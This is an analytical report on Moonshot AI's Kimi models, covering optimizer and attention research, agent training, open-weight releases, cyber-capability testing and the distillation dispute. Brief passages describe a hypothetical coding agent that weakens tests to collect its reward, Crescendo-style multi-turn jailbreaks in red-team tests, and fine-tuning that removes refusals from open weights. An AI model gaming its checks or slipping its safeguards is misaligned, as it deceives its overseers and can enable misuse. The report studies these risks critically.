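$G_t$ is the direction in which the latest batch would change the weights, and $M_t$ is a running total of these directions. $O_t$ is a version of $M_t$ in which every independent direction has about the same strength. If $M_t$ has strength 100 in one direction and 1 in another, Muon makes the two roughly equal, so patterns that rarely appear in the text still affect the weights. The constant $\mu$ sets how long past directions count in the total, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ sets a slight shrinking of the weights.

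In scaling experiments that Moonshot published in February 2025, the optimizer Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss. Yang has since described this as a twofold gain in token efficiency, which is a bit generous, because a run with half the computation would normally use a smaller model as well as less text. The saving in text alone is therefore smaller. Moonshot also measured the gain on models much smaller than K2 and never trained a full-sized K2 with AdamW.

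With Muon, attention scores grew too large at scale. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, some quickly passed 1,000. Given scores that large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single token, and training can become unstable. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after every training step. If it exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys, the two vectors whose product gives the score. For a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. The cap was active early in K2's training, but after about 30% of the steps the scores settled below it. The loss curve had no sudden spikes over all 15.5 trillion tokens. Muon has other side effects, and *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) concerns one of them, the difficulty of spreading tokens evenly among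 experts.

Moonshot also got more use from its training data by having a language model rewrite good text in different styles. Training for ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. But in the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice, and its researchers still listed factual errors and hallucination among the risks of extending the method.

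Moonshot pretrained K2 almost entirely with a window of 4,096 tokens, followed by 60 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the total, with a window of 32,000. It then extended the window to 128,000 tokens with a mathematical adjustment. To make long contexts more efficient, Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling them would have lowered the loss by only about 1% but required 83% more computation to run the model on 128,000 tokens. K2's window was still far shorter than the two million characters Moonshot had advertised for Kimi in March 2024.

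### Training an agent

An agent pursues a task over many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. Ordinary text contains few records of such work, so Moonshot created them. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It then assembled thousands of agents with different sets of tools and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. One model played the user, a simulator returned results with occasional failures, and a judge model kept only the runs that met the criteria. For programming, Moonshot used real code and tests, with more than 10,000 isolated environments running at once.

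Zhu's other difficulty, how to reward a good story, needed a different method. K2 compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the preferred answers earn the reward. To keep these judgements reliable, Moonshot continues to train K2 as a judge on problems with checkable answers. That may improve its judgement in general, but a model that can recognise a correct proof can't necessarily recognise good prose. Because K2 judges its own writing, it could also reward its own recurring faults.

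K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. On 17 July 2025 it ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

Yang discussed agents in a second interview with Zhang Xiaojun that summer. He used OpenAI's five levels of AI (chat, reasoning, agents, innovation and organisation), but didn't think a company had to finish one level before starting the next. He compared a reasoning model to a brain in a vat, which thinks without interacting with the world, whereas an agent acts and learns from the results.

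Yang thought the main weakness of agents was poor generalisation. An agent can do well with the tools and benchmarks it trained on and badly with others. He suggested that AI might solve this by taking part in its own development, which belongs to the innovation level. Training K2 with 20,000 artificial tools was a more immediate attempt, since a model trained with that many is less likely to depend on any one of them.

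He also said that AGI was a direction, and that there would be no moment when anyone could declare it had arrived. He may well be right, but this is hard to reconcile with his 2024 forecast of "some degree of AGI" within three years.

### Cheaper attention

An agent that calls tools hundreds of times builds up a very long history, and full attention over it takes a lot of compute. Moonshot first addressed this in February 2025 with MoBA, which divides the context into blocks and has each token attend only to the few most relevant ones.

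Kimi Linear, in October 2025, makes a larger change. Three out of every four layers replace the growing cache of past tokens with a matrix of fixed size. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for updating it. In slightly simplified notation, a new token with key $k$ and value $v$ changes the memory $S$ as follows:

$$S_{\text{new}}=SD+\beta\,(v-SDk)\,k^\top$$

The matrix $D$ fades the old memory, and it can fade some features faster than others. $SDk$ is what the faded memory would return for this key, so the bracket is the error in that output, and $\beta$ sets how much of the error to correct. If the memory associates "meeting" with three o'clock and the meeting is later moved to four in the text, the update overwrites the old time. Simpler kinds of linear attention would add the new time to the old and return a blend.

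Only a quarter of the layers keep a full cache, so the cache shrinks by up to 75%. For a 200,000-token conversation on the stand-in model from the previous section, that would cut the cache from 65.5 GB to about 16 GB. Moonshot measured generation up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. At AGI-Next, a Beijing summit in January 2026, Yang put the speedup at six to ten times and said the design beat full attention on long tasks, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The test model had 48 billion parameters, far fewer than K2.

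A memory of fixed size can't be lossless, because it has to discard something as the text grows. The model relies on the remaining full-attention layers to look up exact details. In 2024 Yang wanted a model to keep everything, but Kimi Linear suggests that most layers don't need to.

Attention residuals, from March 2026, apply attention across the layers of a network. Each layer normally adds its output to a running sum, but with this method attention sets how much each layer takes from the earlier ones. Moonshot found that a model using attention residuals matched an ordinary model trained with 25% more computation.

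### From one agent to a hundred

K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, combined k1.5's long reasoning with K2's use of tools. It could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, reasoning between them. It scored 44.9% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Moonshot reported a lower score for OpenAI's GPT-5.

At AGI-Next two months later, Yang presented token efficiency and long context as the two routes to stronger agents. He argued that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM lies in long inputs, where its loss is much lower, and that agents need this advantage. OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper supports this comparison. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. Yang's argument here is more careful and better supported than the claim that "every problem is essentially a long-context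 problem".

K2.5, trained on images as well as text, followed on 27 January 2026. It can split a task among up to 100 copies of itself, which Moonshot calls an agent swarm. To find the leading companies in 100 industries, for instance, a main agent can assign one industry to each copy and combine the results. The main agent has to learn when splitting is worthwhile, and early attempts tended to do everything in sequence. Moonshot therefore rewarded parallel work at the start of training, then phased that reward out. It also measured time by the slowest copy in each round, so extra copies brought no benefit unless they shortened the wait. Moonshot reported that the swarm finished some tasks up to 4.5 times faster. A swarm also reduces how much each context window has to hold, because each copy reads only its own material and returns a short result.

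In March 2026, at Nvidia's annual GTC conference, Yang added agent swarms as a third thing to scale, alongside token efficiency and long context. He presented Muon, Kimi Linear and attention residuals as replacements for parts of the standard recipe that were around a decade old. In 2024 he had criticised researchers for "carving details", but he made an exception for algorithms that make scaling work better. These three methods are also detailed work, but they fit that exception.

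Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, built-in vision and a context window of one million tokens. The window brought Moonshot back to roughly the length it had promised in March 2024. Much of the independent testing concerned cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test of writing working attacks on a browser engine, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. In a long attack scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so the comparison is with their full ability rather than what customers could use. These results are limited evidence of how K3 compares in ordinary work.

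### Compute and the American laboratories

Yang has usually treated limited computing power as manageable. In November 2024 he said the gap between China and the United States was fairly constant. He doubted that anyone could sustain pretraining budgets that rose from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $100 billion in successive years. Reinforcement learning started from a lower base, he said, so computing power would not be the bottleneck for a long time and new ideas would matter more. He considered this an advantage for Moonshot.

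Other Chinese researchers at AGI-Next were gloomier. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American computing power was 10 to 100 times greater than China's. He said American laboratories used much of it for next-generation research, while his team needed most of its own to meet existing commitments. Tang Jie, Yang's former supervisor, thought the gap might be widening, because Chinese successes with open models drew attention away from the closed American ones. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the main shortage was of people willing to try something that nobody had yet shown to work.

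Moonshot's record supports parts of both views. The company followed o1 within months and developed its own improvements to optimizers and attention with modest hardware. It trained K2 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export rules, but Washington banned its export in 2023. In November 2025 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Yang replied on Reddit that the figure was not official, and that the cost was hard to state because research and experiments were a major part of it. His team added that American companies had better chips and more of them.

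But the plan now needs more computing power, because long reasoning, hundreds of tool calls and a hundred parallel agents all add to the computation each time someone uses the model. Yang foresaw this in September 2024, when he said that inference would probably grow faster than training. The increased demand makes it harder to defend his view that compute would not be the bottleneck.

### The forecasts of February 2024

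Yang forecast that "we" could reach models trained with $10^{26}$ operations within a year. He was right if he meant the industry, since xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, passed that level by the usual estimates, but not if he meant Moonshot, whose K2 was trained with far fewer.

Yang forecast "some degree of AGI" by early 2027, which he loosely described as AI that can do many of the things people do. By that description, the forecast has held up well. By December 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved famous open conjectures. But the description sets no threshold, so a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to AGI.

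He also expected that within two to three years there would be a unified world model and AI that improves continuously without human data. K3 takes in text and images together, but that is well short of the general representation he described. There has been more progress on self-improvement. K2 learned partly from its own attempts at problems and its own judgements of its answers, but models like K2 still begin by training on trillions of tokens of mostly human text.

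Yang also forecast that models would spend most of their computation on data they had generated themselves. This is harder to check because companies rarely publish how much computation goes to such data, and no public figures confirm the ten-to-one ratio he suggested for 2026. Reinforcement learning has moved in that direction, since the model writes its own training examples.

In November 2024, Yang estimated that pretraining had half to one generation left, and he expected the leading laboratories to use that up in 2025. The estimate was probably too low. His own company went from 1.04 trillion parameters in K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3 a year later. Size alone doesn't prove that pretraining still brings gains, but a company short of computing power would be unlikely to build a model nearly three times as large if it expected little improvement. Yang's confidence in scaling in February 2024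 has held up better than his later doubts about pretraining.

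## Safety, open models and government scrutiny

Yang rarely gives media interviews, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026), and he has said little in public about the dangers of AI. Most of his known remarks on the subject are brief replies to interviewers' questions. They don't form a worked-out position, and his silence on a particular risk isn't evidence that he dismisses it. Moonshot's conduct is more informative, especially since it began releasing its best models for anyone to download.

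### Yang's remarks on risk

In February 2024 Overseas Unicorn asked Yang about explainability, the effort to understand why a model produces a given output, and mentioned the emphasis placed on it by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Yang said explainability was fundamentally a matter of trust. If a model never or almost never hallucinated, he said, nobody would need an explanation, because everything it said would be correct. He added that a model's chain of reasoning could also count as an explanation. He expected scaling to solve hallucination, though not necessarily during pretraining.

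Yang also told the same interviewers that an AI product's long-term value depends on how much personal information users are willing to give it, and that they should feel able to tell it anything, as they would a friend. He didn't want features whose only purpose was to extract that information. He also thought assigning everyone a "lifelong partner" went somewhat against human nature.

Zhang Xiaojun asked more direct questions that month, according to the translation in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*. One was about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who has repeatedly called for more work on AI safety. Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would advance, which made Hinton the opposite of LeCun. This describes Hinton fairly, but it leaves open whether Yang agrees with him about the danger.

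Zhang then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he became chief executive of an "AI empire". Yang said that some preconditions for thinking about this were still missing, but that Moonshot was definitely willing to cooperate with different parts of society and put more safety measures in its models. Asked what he would least like to see as AGI developed, he named nothing and said he was rather optimistic. In November 2024, when asked about competition with ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, he said AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it, though he may only have been playing down the rivalry.

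His fullest known statement came at AGI-Next in January 2026. Near the end of his talk, he described a conversation with Kimi about whether to keep building AGI, given that it could threaten humanity. The answer was to continue, because AI could help with cancer, energy and the design of society, and giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. The other reason given was that every breakthrough carries risks, and fear shouldn't halt progress. The rough translation in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) leaves it unclear whether "my answer" is Yang's or Kimi's, while ChinaTalk treats the passage as a quotation from Kimi. Yang clearly approved of it, and he finished by saying he hoped to go from K4 to K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

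This is an argument against abandoning AI, but many people who worry about AI want something less drastic, such as slower development or stricter tests before release. Those measures would only delay the benefits. Delay also does harm, since people die of cancer in the meantime, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Yang could have made that case, but in the talk he only expressed the hope that people might manage the risks well along the way.

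### What scaling would and wouldn't fix

Yang's answer works best for errors that developers can measure. If a model gets the date of a treaty wrong, they can check the answer, count such mistakes over thousands of questions and train the model to make fewer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does much the same for mathematics and code. Models in 2026 still fabricated answers about long documents, but nothing suggests that better data and more training couldn't fix this kind of error.

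His view that a reliable model needs no explanation is weaker, because somebody first has to know that the model is reliable. At AGI-Next he said that K2 Thinking could correctly solve problems he didn't understand at all. He knew the answers were correct because the test came with an answer key. A scientist working on an open question has no answer key, and so needs an explanation much more. The model's written reasoning helps only partly. Moonshot rewarded k1.5 for correct final answers and for brevity, and neither reward required the reasoning to show how the model actually reached its answer.

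The same problem arises with goals. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can fix the bug, or it can weaken the tests. If the grading doesn't distinguish between them, both get the same reward, and more training strengthens whichever habit the agent picked up. In November 2024 Yang said that people can't label every chain of reasoning, so a hundred human labels would have to guide a much larger amount of learning the AI does by itself. This saves human effort, but any mistakes in those labels also carry over into the learning they guide.

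Scaling also does nothing by itself to prevent misuse. A more accurate model is more useful to everyone, including people who write malware. For example, K3 got better at attacking a browser engine, which also made it more dangerous if misused.

Yang came closer to the problem of goals when he talked about taste at AGI-Next. He said that making a model is essentially creating a worldview, including a view of what values a good AI should pursue. He argued that models will keep their own character, unlike electricity, which is the same in Shenzhen as in Beijing. But if developers have to choose a model's values, they can't settle that choice by adding data and computation. They also have to check that the model ended up with the values they chose.

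### Safety tests and Chinese rules

Moonshot's technical report on K2 includes a short safety evaluation. The team used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, to compare K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The prompts covered areas such as crime, misinformation and privacy. Some were plain requests and others were disguised, for instance by encoding the text, which made little difference. A method called Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns, was generally more successful at getting unsafe responses from the models. The team acknowledged that the results depended partly on human reviewers' subjective judgement.

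Such tests measure how often the released model refuses. They are much less useful for judging what it could do after someone trains the refusals out, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try. The outside tests of K3's hacking ability in the previous section are more informative about that because they measured how far the model could get in an attack.

China's rules focus on what chatbots tell the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000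 test questions, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. But a model could meet all these targets and still write working exploits or cheat on its programming tests. The filing rules also have no effect on a user abroad who runs downloaded weights.

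Official concern has since widened. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* said this probably meant AI systems running out of control, and noted that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Moonshot was not among the 16 companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, though Zhipu (now Z.ai) was. The signatories promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

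### From closed to open models

Zhang also asked in February 2024 about using open-source models. Yang said open source was behind closed source, and the gap didn't look temporary. He argued that anyone could contribute to traditional open-source software, but many contributors to open models lacked the computing power to show that their work was effective, so talent and capital would gather in closed companies. If he had a leading model, he said, open-sourcing it would be "most likely unreasonable". He thought companies that were behind might do it, since their models were worthless anyway, or companies might release small models to disrupt the market.

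Seventeen months later, Moonshot released K2's weights. DeepSeek had overtaken Moonshot in the meantime, and Yang had said that companies in that position might open their models, so the release contradicts his earlier remarks less than it appears to. In *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, Chen described the release as an attempt to keep an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek.

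Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, gave the team's reasons in a blog post that month. He wrote that an open model would attract far more attention than another closed one, and that outside developers would improve the software around it, which they had started doing within a day. He also argued that openness forces higher technical standards, because a company can't make up for a weak model with hidden systems on its own servers when anyone can run the weights and check the results.

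Yang has since emphasised industry standards. At AGI-Next he said he hoped Chinese open models would come to set them. In March 2026 he gave a keynote on open-source AI at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. *杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* (Li, 2026) reports that he spent much of it on replacing technical standards that the industry had used for about ten years. These reasons for openness are commercial and technical, as were his reasons against it in 2024.

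K3 fits his old reasoning less well because it came much closer to the best American models. But Moonshot had a practical reason to release the weights, since other companies could then serve the model on their own machines. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It released the weights later in July.

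The K3 licence lets Moonshot earn money from those companies. K2 had the permissive MIT licence with one added paragraph, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called "janky". It required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's terms go further. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* explained that companies and researchers should still be able to use the model internally for free, but anyone who wants to sell it as a service has to make a deal with Moonshot. It described the need for revenue as understandable, given the cost of training K3 and the prospect of a stock market listing.

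It also saw a new risk, because the US government was debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open models. The government would find it hard to stop people from copying a free file, but much easier to target a contract under which an American cloud company pays Moonshot.

### Open weights and hacking

The safety argument for open weights is that they let many more people examine a model and use it for defence. Moonshot says they help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own servers without sending confidential code to another company. Outside researchers can also look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

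However, releasing a model's weights is permanent. A company that hosts its own model can block an abusive customer, watch for attacks and improve its safeguards. Once the weights are public, it has far less power to do any of this. K3's size offers some protection, since its files take up 1.56 terabytes and would fill about twenty 80 GB GPUs, but a criminal group can rent that many. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected more broadly, writing that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Ball's objection is more about who should control AI than about hacking.

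Moonshot recognised the problem in October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks, while trying to preserve the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

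Leaving out data is a better safeguard for an open model than training it to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill rather than just stop it from refusing. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained small models on data from which text about dangerous biology had been removed. Hostile fine-tuning for 10,000 steps restored little of the missing knowledge, but the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. K3.1 Pro has a context window of one million tokens, enough for a large collection of hacking manuals. Yang argued for long context on the grounds that a model can learn what it needs from the user's input, and this would also apply when the user is an attacker.

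The filtering also had a modest measured effect. The model lost only about a tenth of its score and still did better than its predecessor, probably because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a real limit that goes well beyond the general willingness Yang expressed in 2024. But the limit rises each time a closed American model gets better at hacking, so Moonshot can then release a more dangerous open model and still keep its word.

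Beijing may set a stricter limit. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If officials treat posting weights online as an export, the rules could affect later Kimi models.

### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training their models on Claude's outputs. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 3.4 million by Moonshot. According to Anthropic, metadata from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

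If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 3.4 million exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text Moonshot used to pretrain K2. The exchanges could still matter a lot in fine-tuning, because good examples of an agent at work are scarce.

The White House joined the dispute in July, days after K3's launch. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several researchers objected to the lack of evidence and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic made further allegations in September, and a Chinese regulator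 and members of the US Congress have opened inquiries.

The innovations are good evidence that Moonshot doesn't merely copy. It published its work on Muon and Kimi Linear well before K3, and a company can't get a new attention design by collecting Claude's answers. But a model with an original design can still be trained on those answers, so the innovations don't rebut the specific charge. To settle it, somebody would have to compare Anthropic's account records with Moonshot's training data, and neither company has both.

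Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety problem, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects Claude's most useful answers has little reason to collect its refusals. The argument is weaker against Moonshot, which could release a model without strong safeguards even without learning from Claude.

Companies that sell Moonshot's models are also concerned about distillation. Databricks, an American data company, offers the models on terms that forbid customers from using them or their outputs to train or distill a competing system.
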